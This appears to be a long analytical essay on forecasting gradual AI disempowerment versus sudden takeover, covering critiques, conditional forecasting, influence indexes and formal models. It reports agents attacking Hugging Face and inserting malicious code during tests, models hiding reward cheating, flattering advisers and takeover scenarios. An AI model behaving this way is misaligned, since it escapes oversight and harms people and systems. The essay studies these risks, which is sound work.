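Some critics give the slow risk low priority because they think it is unlikely to happen on its own. The most detailed criticism is Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he describes as very rough notes. Davidson argues that the convincing versions of the thesis either need misaligned AI or end with a small group of people holding power over everyone else. He knows of no other version as plausible as a takeover by power-seeking AI or a coup by people using AI.

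On the economy, Davidson agrees that wages would disappear but argues that people would still own capital, which AI systems could invest for them. If AI systems earned wages, competition might push those wages down to the cost of running them, or governments could tax them at more than 50%. A few people would become extremely rich while others lost economic power, but humans would still own the wealth. The 80,000 Hours interviewer Rob Wiblin put a similar objection to David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, saying that if people own all the AI systems, they also receive the income.

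Davidson expects people with money to decide which cultural products sell, whoever produces them. He thinks people who fall for addictive or harmful content will visibly do badly, and others will copy those who flourish. He also doubts that the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies would compete until they had all lost control. If their AI systems were aligned, truthful AI advisers could warn them, and the group would be small enough to reach an agreement. He guesses that humans losing all power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

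Defenders of the thesis reply that people who own capital still depend on the state to enforce their property rights. Income collected in someone's name may also give that person little control. His Majesty's Revenue and Customs collects Britain's taxes, for example, but the king has no real say over the money. Defenders also argue that culture shapes what people want to buy, so AI systems that produced most culture could change the demand that Davidson relies on to keep culture in check.

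The comparison with kings can also support the critics. English kings lost their power in open conflict. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I, and a revolution removed James II from the throne. If people lost power to AI in a similar way, forecasters would have many datable events to ask about, and the process might look much like an ordinary AI takeover.

Duvenaud and his coauthors think the thesis can hold even if everyone has a loyal AI representative. In the comments on *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, one of them says the crux is whether collective action problems become easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together. In these problems, everyone would gain from cooperating but each has a reason not to. For example, AI diplomats for small states in an arms race might negotiate an end to it, or they might race to make threats they couldn't take back. This author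 is not certain of the answer.

Davidson also tried to build the best case for the other side, and found it more convincing than he expected. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies, several rival blocs of countries and hundreds of firms adapting AI for customers. Customers choose AI systems that flatter them and play down the dangers, then adopt ideologies that justify letting AI pursue its own aims. People who object use less AI and start fewer companies, so they gradually lose influence. The scenario requires AI to be slightly misaligned but not seeking power, and Davidson doubts that it would stay that way. Millions of AI systems would be working on alignment at more than 100 times human speed, and they would probably either solve the problem or turn out to be sabotaging the work.

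Some of the disagreement is about labels. Davidson finds the thesis much more convincing if most people slowly lose their influence while an elite keeps its own, even if nobody set out to seize power. That outcome would be both gradual disempowerment for most citizens and a concentration of power, so a funder who budgeted separately for the two might count the same danger twice. In the discussion of Kulveit and colleagues' paper, one of its authors also says the process interests them partly because it makes an AI takeover more likely.

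The critics' estimates can still change the ranking. If the combined chance of extreme concentration of power and a catastrophe from misaligned AI were 20%, Davidson's ratio would put the chance of everyone losing power despite aligned AI at about 2%, well below the 8% threshold in the earlier example. Another participant in the discussion puts the combined chance of gradual disempowerment, extreme concentration of power and loss of democracy at about 40%, and the chance of a direct AI takeover after precautions at 10%. A sudden risk of 10% raises the threshold to 40%, so even this forecaster would have no clear reason to fund the slow risk first.

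### Speed, and the warnings of 2026

Timing is another reason to prioritize sudden catastrophes. Davidson argues that by the time people notice an AI takeover or an AI-assisted coup, it may be too late to respond, and powerful opponents will be resisting. A gradual process gives people time to learn what is going wrong and to use better AI against it, so he suggests leaving most of the work on gradual risks until later. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the problems in a similar order in *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*. In "Phase 1", people have to align AI and prevent catastrophic misuse, and if they fail, they never reach the later problem of keeping their influence.

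Mowshowitz also warns that "gradual" might mean only a few years. People might notice the problem only once it had become costly to reverse. 80,000 Hours gives the example of a company board that tries to overrule its AI and sees the share price collapse. Waiting makes sense only if people can still act on what they learn, and the thesis of gradual disempowerment is that they might not be able to.

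Incidents in 2026 strengthened the case for working on sudden risks first. In July, OpenAI was testing AI agents on cybersecurity tasks in a supposedly isolated environment. Fakti.bg's *Paul Christiano* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI* reports that an agent based on Anthropic's Claude tried to insert malicious code into an open-source software package during a British government institute's test.

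Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September. The day after joining, he warned of a possible "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", as Raj reports in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*. In November he gave three public lectures in Toronto, which Christiano and Wiblin published with an introduction. He said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, in which AI systems pursuing their own goals would control events and nobody could stop them.

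Christiano bases this on how companies train AI. Training rewards high scores, so models learn to cheat. When trainers penalize cheating, the models sometimes learn to hide it better. He thinks the Hugging Face attack followed nearly the same course that an attempted takeover would. The main differences were that the agents did not come to treat people as obstacles and did not aim to take full control.

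He also expects AI to speed up its own development. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) describes a test he cites, built from freelance jobs that take about ten hours. AI systems completed fewer than 2% of the jobs acceptably a year earlier, and now complete around 40%. Over two months, he raised his estimate of the chance of sustained acceleration from 50% to about two thirds, although he had little confidence in the data. In BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he says there is "really no evidence" that progress will slow within four years.

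Christiano has no quantitative model of the risk, and says that any number is a subjective opinion. Infobae cites his September estimates of a 4% chance of a catastrophic loss of control within one year and 15% within three. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports a different estimate, a 1 in 3 chance that an AI powerful enough to overthrow a government will exist within a year if development doesn't slow, though such an AI might not try to.

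None of these arguments depends on which questions a forecasting platform asked. Mowshowitz notes that, apart from the timing, Christiano might have described much the same danger in 2016. Christiano had also written years earlier about a slow failure in which humanity goes out "with a whimper", so his urgency about a fast takeover can't come from overlooking a slow one.

The AI researcher Gary Marcus, whom Antena 3 cites, reads the evidence differently. He accepts that AI could worsen cyberattacks and biological threats but sees no credible near-term path to extinction. Some of the evidence is also private. Christiano says that three METR researchers spent weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and reached a conclusion similar to his, but couldn't publish the results. Relying on incidents may also create a streetlight bias, since investigators could count the messages that OpenAI's agents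 had sent but would have no comparable record of a slow loss of influence.

In the podcast, Christiano proposes pausing progress in AI algorithms until security and alignment are good enough to continue. A pause would also give governments and workers more time to adapt to automation, so a funder could support it because of either risk without first deciding which was larger.

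## Conditional questions and early indicators

Philip Tetlock proposes approaching a question that is too large to resolve through a "question cluster", a set of smaller questions that forecasters can score. Nobody can declare on a fixed date that the standoff between North and South Korea has become more dangerous, but forecasters can predict whether the North will test a rocket this year, set off a nuclear device or cut the telephone hotline to the South. Each answer shifts the larger judgment a little. A cluster on gradual disempowerment might include questions about labor's share of income, the number of authoritarian states among large economies and entry-level hiring.

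Someone still has to decide how much weight to give each answer when combining a cluster of questions, such as Metaculus' questions about American decline. Conditional questions help because forecasters say in advance how much each answer would change their minds.

### From an interview to a score

McCaslin and colleagues use a method they call a conditional tree to find questions about early events that would make an important later outcome more or less likely. In their study, the outcome was AI-caused extinction by 2100. They interviewed 24 people, who named such events for several dates in turn and estimated the probability of extinction if each event happened. The default dates were 2030, 2050 and 2070, but people who expected fast progress could choose earlier ones. Most interviewees learned the method in about ten minutes. Each could win $1,000 if their interview produced one of the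 best questions.

The question writers tried to keep each expert's meaning in the 75 questions, but they moved thresholds or dropped conditions when the answer looked too certain. They left several ideas unfinished, and these covered both slow and sudden harms, so the writers don't appear to have filtered out slow harms in particular. One slow harm combined falling numbers of friendships with falling faith in institutions, and another was "runaway capitalism" in which property owners survive but the economy is "getting crazy". The sudden harms included a new weapon comparable to the atomic bomb and a war on the scale of the Second World War.

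Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question, and the researchers used these quick answers to choose a shorter list. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each question that remained. They estimated the probability of the indicator, *c*, and the probability of the ultimate outcome, *U*, if the indicator happened. The probability of *U* if the indicator does not happen follows from the law of total probability:

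P(*U*) = P(*c*) × P(*U* | *c*) + P(not *c*) × P(*U* | not *c*)

Forecasters' first answers often broke the law of total probability. For example, someone who gives extinction a 1% chance cannot consistently give a 20% chance to an event that would raise it to 10%, because that event alone would account for a 2% chance of extinction. The survey software prompted forecasters to revise such answers.

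McCaslin and colleagues rank questions by value of information (VOI), which is how far learning the answer to one question is expected to change a forecaster's belief about another. They measure the change from an old probability *p* to a new probability *q* with the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

D(*q*, *p*) = *q* × ln(*q* / *p*) + (1 − *q*) × ln[(1 − *q*) / (1 − *p*)]

The divergence is zero if the forecaster's belief stays the same. VOI is its average over the two possible answers, weighted by how likely each one is:

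VOI = P(*c*) × D(P(*U* | *c*), P(*U*)) + P(not *c*) × D(P(*U* | not *c*), P(*U*))

Someone who is already nearly certain has little left to learn, so their VOI is always small. To compare people fairly, McCaslin and colleagues divide it by the most that the person could learn, which is the VOI of finding out whether *U* itself will happen:

Maximum VOI = −P(*U*) × ln P(*U*) − [1 − P(*U*)] × ln[1 − P(*U*)]

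One superforecaster in the study gave extinction a probability of 0.1%. This person thought the "administrative disempowerment" question had a 0.5% chance of resolving Yes by 2030, but would raise the extinction estimate to 10% if it did. The Yes answer then contributes 0.5% × 10% = 0.05 percentage points of the original 0.1%. The other 0.05 points belong to the 99.5% of cases with a No, so a No would lower the estimate to about 0.05%. The divergence is 0.3666 for a Yes and 0.00015 for a No, which gives

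VOI = 0.005 × 0.3666 + 0.995 × 0.00015 ≈ 0.00198

The maximum score for this forecaster is about 0.00791, so the question's score is 25% of the maximum. More than nine tenths of that score comes from the possibility of a Yes answer, even though the forecaster was almost sure the answer would be No.

### The scores

The superforecasters rated 13 questions from the interviews and ten popular ones from forecasting platforms. Eleven experts who were worried about AI rated some of the same questions, with four to six experts rating each. The table gives average percentages of maximum VOI.

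| Indicator | Deadline | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the response is weak | 2050 | 6.34% | Not asked |
| Administrative disempowerment | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Developers shut down an AI system that seeks power | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| No aligned AGI exists | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| OpenAI says it has solved superintelligence alignment (best platform question) | 2027 | 0.28% | Not asked |
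| Failing institutions | 2050 | 0.26% | 0.25% |

Among questions with deadlines up to 2030, the superforecasters found those from the interviews nine times as informative on average as the popular platform questions (p = .025). For later deadlines the ratio was eleven, but that result could more easily be due to chance (p = .10). Platform questions about AI-made movies and chess scored 0.00%.

The comparison is somewhat biased toward the interview questions. The same eight people helped choose the shorter list and then rated it, whereas the platform questions were chosen for their popularity, and platforms don't select questions to maximize VOI. One superforecaster's 25% score in the worked example also accounts for most of the 3.55% average for administrative disempowerment. The other seven averaged only about 0.5%, and replacing the extreme answer with their average would lower the ratio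 from nine to about six. McCaslin and colleagues keep such answers because an outlier in a tiny group may represent a real faction in a larger one, but they warn readers not to put much weight on the ratings.

Even the better questions leave most of the uncertainty unresolved. Interview questions with deadlines up to 2030 averaged about 1.2% of the maximum score. For the experts, early questions averaged 0.63% and later ones 5.9%, and removing any one question or respondent did not eliminate this difference. The people most worried about extinction therefore expected to learn little from the signs that would arrive early enough to be most useful.

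Forecasters also change their estimates for reasons other than the listed indicators. Between July 2023 and the spring of 2024, two of seven superforecasters roughly quadrupled their extinction estimates, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%, although none of the indicators had resolved. McCaslin and colleagues think the cause may have been events in those months or working through combinations of indicators.

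### Administrative disempowerment

The expert behind this question imagined a "warning shot" in which AI locks many people out of control over their own lives in some administrative domain. It would cause significant harm, and the authorities would respond with a poor workaround or security theater. The writers turned this into five conditions, and the question resolves Yes if AI systems in any country meet one of them by 2030:

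- They keep at least 1% of the population from a significant part of their money, or freeze domestic assets worth at least 0.5% of GDP, for a year or more.
- They prevent at least 5% of voting-age citizens in a liberal democracy from taking part in a national election.
- They restrict the movement of more than 3% of residents for at least three months.
- They restrict lawful internet access for more than 10% of the population for at least three months.
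- They legally bar more than 5% of citizens from certain housing or jobs for at least a year.

Each condition combines a share of the population with a minimum duration or an election, so an administrator can say when a gradual process has gone too far. A government might extend automated screening of travelers a little every year and cross the 3% line without anyone deciding to. The writers chose high thresholds. In 2016 the US No Fly List had 81,000 people on it, less than a hundredth of the number the travel condition would require.

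The question leaves out the expert's condition about a poor response, so a year-long freeze that a court ended with compensation would count the same as one that nobody could undo. A government that deliberately used AI to censor the internet might also produce a Yes, even if its officials remained in charge. The question covers a world where AI administers people harshly, which is only one way people might lose influence.

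### Extinction as the target

The main weakness of the scores is the outcome at the end of the tree. McCaslin and colleagues use the XPT's definition of extinction, a human population below 5,000, which is a discrete outcome even if it comes about slowly. A question about a slow harm can score well only if forecasters think the harm makes extinction more or less likely.

This problem is worst for the question on failing institutions. It resolves Yes if, by 2050, charitable giving by the richest 1% of Americans falls by 40% as a share of their wealth or income, the United States or the European Union loses ten points on a corruption index, or the share of countries or people under autocratic rule rises by 40%. Both groups gave it a score of about a quarter of one percent, and on average neither would have raised its extinction estimate if the question resolved Yes. Someone who worries about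 gradual disempowerment might consider a 40% rise in autocracy part of the harm itself.

The VOI formula uses only the forecaster's beliefs, so the ultimate outcome does not have to be resolvable. Researchers could therefore put disempowerment at the end of the tree. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) offers a possible definition, in which surviving humans have lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilization and permanently lost any realistic means of restoring it. Forecasters would need to interpret the definition the same way, and the paper acknowledges that deciding which kinds of influence matter is partly a value judgment.

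Suppose a forecaster gives permanent disempowerment a 10% chance. The table uses the superforecasters' average probabilities for two of the indicators, but the effects on disempowerment are invented.

| Indicator | Chance of Yes | Disempowerment if Yes | Score for extinction (survey) | Score for disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million, weak response | 6% | 15% | 6.34% | 0.2% |
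| Failing institutions | 31% | 20% | 0.26% | 7% |

With these numbers, the ranking reverses. If failing institutions raised the chance of disempowerment only to 12%, their score would be about 0.3%, and the two indicators would score nearly the same. The choice of target can therefore matter a great deal, but only a new survey could show whether forecasters hold beliefs like these.

Such a survey would have to avoid favoring questions just because they overlap with the outcome they are meant to predict. For example, if people think of disempowerment partly as autocracy, a question about autocracy will score well, but it would measure only one part of the harm and might give little early warning of the rest.

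McCaslin and colleagues suggest surveying their participants again after the 2030 questions resolve, to see whether they change their extinction estimates as they said they would. Researchers could do the same for estimates of disempowerment. This would test whether forecasters can predict how they will revise their estimates, but not whether those estimates are right.

### Slow and rapid AI progress

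LEAP's conditional questions specify how far AI advances, so forecasters don't have to predict that, and they usually concern an outcome that someone can count. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid scenario it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. Critics dispute LEAP's use of these scenarios in another question, but for the outcomes here the scenarios give forecasters two distinct futures to compare. The table shows median expert forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute.

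| Outcome | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity, by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| The same, by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| AI's share of all global catastrophic risk | About 30% | 67% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

Under rapid progress, experts saw a 25% chance that cybercrime losses would reach at least $93 billion. Many expected deepfakes and personalized messages to make fraud more common. The median expert gave a 25% chance that at least four of the ten largest economies would be authoritarian states by 2040, and a 5% chance that at least five would be. Forecasters who expected more democratic backsliding argued that AI would strengthen surveillance, censorship and repression.

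These results weaken the idea that only sudden catastrophes suit conditional forecasting. Forecasters gave usable numbers for fraud losses, which accumulate, and for the decay of democracies, which can take years. The fivefold rise in catastrophe risk isn't comparable to the 52% rise in cybercrime losses, because the first compares small probabilities of mass death and the second compares amounts of money that people will almost certainly lose.

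### When an indicator stays flat

The following wave, in June and July 2026, covered possible benefits of AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert forecast a US life expectancy of 95 years in 2100 if AI progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow. Forecasts of global life satisfaction hardly varied with the speed of AI progress. People around the world rated their lives at an average of 5.44 out of 10 in 2025, and most medians for 2040 were about 5.5 or 5.6. No group's median exceeded 6.1 in any scenario.

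Forecasters may expect AI to have little effect on people's satisfaction, or the measure itself may change too little to show the effect. Many of them pointed out that it had barely moved through the 2008 financial crisis, the COVID-19 pandemic and the recent inflation, so it could also miss a slow loss of influence. It may miss benefits too, since the forecasters expected it to stay nearly flat even if people lived ten years longer. Some who predicted flat or lower satisfaction mentioned a "crisis in human purpose", so a flat forecast doesn't mean that nobody expected harm.

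How much a flat indicator should reassure people depends on how likely it would be to stay flat if the harm were real. Suppose someone gives a serious slow harm a 20% chance. If life satisfaction would stay flat 95% of the time without the harm and 90% of the time with it, then a flat result lowers the estimate only to

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 19%

With a more sensitive measure that stayed flat only 30% of the time when the harm was real, the estimate would fall to about 7%. Forecasters can roughly estimate these rates from past crises before adding an indicator to a portfolio. The test is imperfect because a measure that stayed flat during a crisis may have been accurate if people had adapted.

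People can grow richer during relative disempowerment, so their life satisfaction might hold steady or even rise. One of the 75 questions in the conditional trees study resolves yes only if very high economic growth coincides with a fall of at least 30% in two or more European measures of well-being. That question could identify a boom that leaves people miserable, but it would miss a loss of control if people remained comfortable.

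### Conditions that never occur and causes that aren't there

When the condition of a conditional question fails, platforms usually annul the question, because there is no outcome to compare with the forecast. The superforecasters gave administrative disempowerment a 16% chance on average, so there is about an 84% chance that nobody will learn how they would have reacted to it. For the forecaster in the worked example, that chance was 99.5%. A careless answer about such an unlikely event barely lowers the forecaster's expected score, yet it can dominate a ranking. The law of total probability limits such answers a little. Given a 0.5% chance of the event and a 0.1% chance of extinction, this forecaster could not have raised the extinction estimate above 20%.

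LEAP has a similar difficulty. At most one of its scenarios will come true, so nobody can observe the difference between slow and rapid progress in 2031. If cybercrime losses reach $70 billion after rapid progress, that supports the forecast for rapid progress but doesn't test the one for slow progress. Organizers can reduce the problem by choosing more likely conditions, and McCaslin and colleagues asked their interviewees for events with at least a 10% chance. That threshold would exclude many of the most alarming early signs.

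A conditional probability also does not show what causes what. McCaslin and colleagues did not require the links in their trees to be causal, and reading them that way could be badly misleading. If the superforecasters learned that no aligned AGI existed by 2070, they would on average lower their extinction estimates to about 0.8 times their previous level, while the experts would raise theirs by half. The superforecasters may have reasoned that a world without aligned AGI is probably a world without any AGI. An official who read their number as an effect might conclude that blocking alignment research makes people safer.

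The same caution applies to LEAP's fivefold difference in catastrophe risk. Forecasters gave a causal explanation, saying that rapid progress leaves governments and the public less time to adapt. But a world with rapid progress might also have looser regulation or fiercer competition between states, and slowing AI would not necessarily remove those. Estimating what a policy would achieve requires asking forecasters about the policy itself, for example by comparing forecasts with and without a particular law.

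### Indexes of human influence

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking human influence through separate economic, cultural and political metrics. In a follow-up, one of the coauthors calls for a representative portfolio of indicators that also allows for what is important but hard to measure. The coauthor wants the indicators to make sense to governments, but notes that governments might themselves have reasons to reduce their citizens' influence. In a summary of his interview with David Duvenaud, Wiblin lists several emerging projects, including a "Gradual Disempowerment Index" to track how much agency people are losing over time.

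The most detailed proposal covers culture. *Memetic Capture* (2026) describes a Cultural Human Influence Index with four parts:

Index = *w*₁ × production + *w*₂ × selection + *w*₃ × participation + *w*₄ × diversity

Production is the share of widely consumed works created mainly by people, weighted by the attention the works receive. Selection is the share of decisions about distributing culture made by people. Participation measures how much people interact with one another compared with how much they interact with AI. Diversity compares the variety of AI-made and AI-selected culture with that of the country's earlier human culture. The weights add up to 1 and depend on each jurisdiction's priorities.

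In a weighted sum, a gain in one part can hide a loss in another. If AI systems replaced half of the human-made share of culture, production could fall from 0.8 to 0.4. If their output also became more varied, diversity could rise from 0.4 to 0.8, and an index with equal weights would stay the same. A government could also improve its score by changing the weights. Publishing the four parts separately would make both problems easier to see.

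An indicator can lose its value once people have a reason to improve their score on it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. If a law required 60% of popular culture to be made by people, studios might put human names on work that AI had drafted. If regulators counted decisions that a person had approved, companies could hire staff to approve everything. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests testing such staff by sending them decisions they ought to reject and seeing whether they do. A reader replied that the test would mainly catch failures someone had anticipated, and would miss institutions that identify a problem correctly but are slow to act or afraid of liability.

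The same post makes a more basic objection to measures of AI use. If programmers let AI write all their code, the share of AI-written code would be the same whether they had lost control of their work or gained a powerful tool. In LEAP, experts predicted that American chatbot users would on average want about $450 to give up AI for a month in 2026, and $1,500 in 2030 if progress is rapid. A rising price could likewise mean that AI has become more useful or that people can no longer manage without it. The post recommends also interviewing users and checking whether they can still predict what a system will do.

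*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) tries to separate help from harm mathematically, for one person who takes advice from an AI system. Its index is

Disempowerment = value the person could secure alone − expected value with the adviser

Both values use the person's original goals. The index is negative if the adviser helps the person reach those goals and positive if it leaves the person less able to reach them. The paper sets aside the possibility that the adviser changes what the person wants, although this is close to the cultural harm that worries Kulveit and colleagues. The index would also be hard to apply to a whole country, because nobody can observe what its citizens would have achieved without AI.

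*Who's in Charge?* (2026) analyzes real conversations with an AI assistant and finds users who treat it as an authority, as well as users who appear to follow complete scripts it wrote for personal decisions. In data from user feedback, conversations with the potential for disempowerment became more common over time. The paper leaves the cause uncertain, and a change in who sends feedback might produce the same rise. The researchers chose to study what they call situational disempowerment, which includes having inaccurate beliefs about reality, partly because it was tractable. Forecasters could use the results to write a resolvable question about the rate of such conversations next year, but choosing a topic partly for its tractability is also a small example of streetlight bias.

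All these measures describe how much influence people have at a single point in time. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out, people routinely delegate decisions and keep the ability to take them back, so low influence isn't necessarily permanent. Institutions could test whether people are still able to take over by temporarily working without AI. A tax office, for example, could do this for a week, much as hospitals test their backup generators, and forecasters could predict how many returns its staff would process.

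## Scenario work

Suppose a benefits office starts using an AI system that recommends which claims to approve. Staff check every recommendation at first, then only a sample, because the system makes fewer mistakes than they do. The office hires fewer trainees. Each of these decisions is reasonable when the managers make it, but ten years later, managers who want to overrule the system have nobody left who can assess a claim without it.

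A forecaster could separately estimate the error rate, the share of claims that staff check and the number of trainees, but the estimates would not show that hiring fewer trainees makes the earlier decisions harder to reverse. A scenario can show this because it follows the effect of one change on the next. It can also include several institutions at once. In a scenario by Kulveit and colleagues, falling wages make citizens dependent on a state that no longer needs their taxes.

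*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023) suggests that people might collectively lose power without anyone objecting along the way, because the risk, even if real, may seem too small to any one organization to cause concern. It adds that studying a single decision by an AI system probably won't reveal the reasons for a long series of decisions.

Writing a scenario can also expose forecasts that don't fit together. Someone might predict that AI will do most office work by 2035 and, separately, that university enrollment will hardly change. Both could be right, but a writer who included both in a scenario would have to explain why students were still training for office jobs.

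### Futures without probabilities, single stories and formal models

Exploratory scenarios describe several possible futures without assigning probabilities to them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organization RAND, compares them to defense planning, in which planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. Such scenarios suit slow harms because nobody has to judge later whether a forecast came true. But a scenario that makes no prediction can't turn out wrong, so it doesn't help planners choose between a plausible danger and a far-fetched one.

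A single-path narrative describes one course of events in detail. The best-known example in AI is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Eli Lifland, a coauthor of the scenario, says the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail. He acknowledges that vaguer claims are more likely to be true, but he thinks working through a specific hypothesis is valuable even if it is unlikely.

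Formal models replace the story with explicit assumptions and derive what follows from them. For example, MIT describes a model in which accurate AI advice gives people less reason to learn things for themselves. Because their learning also builds the general knowledge that everyone shares, that knowledge shrinks even as each person gains from the advice. Moderately accurate AI can make people better off overall, but very accurate AI makes them worse off, and there is a tipping point in the stock of shared knowledge. That conclusion would be hard to reach by telling a story, because better advice sounds like an improvement at every step. The model does not show that a real society has such a tipping point.

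### The RAND model of human agency

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, model the slow loss of influence directly. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. Their central concept is the decisive coalition, a set of members who get their way whenever they agree, whatever the others want. A decisive coalition is minimal if removing any one member would end that power. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

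A five-member board that decides by majority vote can illustrate these measures. Any three members form a minimal coalition, so there are always ten. The table shows what happens if AI systems replace the people one at a time.

| People on the board | AI systems on the board | Coalitions of people only | Mixed coalitions | Coalitions of AI only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
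| 3 | 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Each replacement changes one seat, but the effects are uneven. The first eliminates six of the ten coalitions in which people can decide alone, and the third eliminates the last one. The three AI systems can then decide without the two remaining people, who need the support of an AI system to decide anything.

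Moon and Boudreaux identify three ways AI can reduce human agency. One is human disenfranchisement, in which automation removes people from decisions. If two people left the five-person board and nobody replaced them, a majority would be two people instead of three. Another is AI enfranchisement, in which AI systems effectively join the group that decides. The table combines both, because each new AI member takes a person's seat.

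The third mechanism is agenda control, in which AI shapes the options people see. RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (Boudreaux, 2026) calls it the most subtle of the three. Suppose all five members of a board are people, but an AI system reduces 40 budget proposals to three before they meet. The board can't choose any of the other 37 and may never learn that they existed. A count of votes would still put this board in the top row of the table, so an auditor would have to treat the AI system as an extra member with a veto. Deciding when such a veto is a problem would also be hard, since committee chairs and civil servants have always narrowed options for others. A reasonable test might be whether board members can see what the system left out and put it back.

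In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. Moon and Boudreaux suggest monitoring how close a society is to this point, but that distance is an imperfect marker of disempowerment, because the single coalition could be a small group of people. Conversely, the last row of the table has ten minimal coalitions even though people have no votes. An observer would therefore need to know who belongs to the coalitions as well as how many there are.

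Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to regain control. The AI systems would have to agree to return it, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly and complicated. The benefits office could guard against the loss of skills by continuing to train new staff.

As warning signs, Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how long they have to decide, and how many tasks an AI system has authority over. He cares more about trends than single readings. The override rate is promising for a forecasting question because an agency could resolve it from its own records, but it is ambiguous. If officials go from overriding 8% of recommendations to 1%, the system may have improved or the officials may have stopped reading the recommendations. An independent check of the recommendations would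 help distinguish the two. If 5% were still wrong, officials who overrode only 1% would be missing at least four in five errors.

Moon and Boudreaux also recommend setting minimum levels of human participation in areas such as democratic government, military operations and critical infrastructure, and testing whether organizations could restore human decision-making. Boudreaux and his colleagues are developing "agency audits" to assess how each new AI model might affect human decisions. Moon and Boudreaux's model gives people who worry about gradual disempowerment something definite to measure, but it doesn't estimate how likely the harm is or when it might occur.

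### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* is easier to check because it contains dates and numbers. In the story, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates coding and then AI research, and superintelligent AI arrives by the end of 2027. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* recounts one of its endings, in which AI wipes out humanity around 2030 to make room for its own infrastructure.

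In early 2026 the group compared the story's predictions for 2025 with what had happened. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts quantitative progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. The story allows about 21 months between its publication and the start of the rapid takeoff in January 2027. At 65% of that pace, the wait would be

21 / 0.65 ≈ 32 months

which moves the start to late 2027 and the arrival of superintelligence to mid-2029. The group also expects growth in computing power and research staff to slow down, and after adjusting for this it gets a takeoff from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

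The 65% depends on how the group combined its results. Seven of the 15 quantitative predictions were about computing power. To keep these seven from dominating, the group averaged within each category first and got figures between 58% and 66%. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. In July 2026 the group gave a preliminary update that put the pace nearer 75%, which is a separate estimate from the 75% mean.

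Some predictions were easy to grade. In the story, AI scored 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by mid-2025, but the best real score was 74.5%. The story's leading company had $18 billion in annualized revenue, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion. The story also had a company reaching a $500 billion valuation in June 2025, and OpenAI was valued at that much in October.

Even when its predictions were numerical, the group sometimes had to decide what it had predicted. METR measures the length of coding tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. That length grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central projection from the group's 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace in the graph the group originally published, which contained an error.

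The qualitative predictions left more room for judgment. The story predicted that AI agents that operate a computer for their users would struggle to become popular, which the authors judge correct. It also predicted no more incidents as extreme as Bing's Sydney persona. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". A footnote had limited the prediction to behavior that users didn't encourage, and Grok's was partly prompted by users. The authors therefore leave it unclear whether the incident counts, whereas a forecasting platform would have had to decide.

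Other passages in *AI 2027* are even harder to grade, such as the one in which OpenBrain's researchers wonder whether their model is deeply committed to honesty or has only learned to appear honest. A reader commenting on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* points out that people can grade benchmarks and revenue rigorously but can't grade a claim that a model is aligned until something goes wrong.

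The group graded almost no predictions about slow social change. The closest were that agents would begin to transform coding and research, and that many companies would fit unreliable agents into their work. Both concern how widely people use AI, which could rise whether or not people were losing influence. Predictions about slow change were scarce partly because the graded period covered less than nine months. In that time, a believer in gradual disempowerment and a skeptic would expect nearly the same statistics on wages and government.

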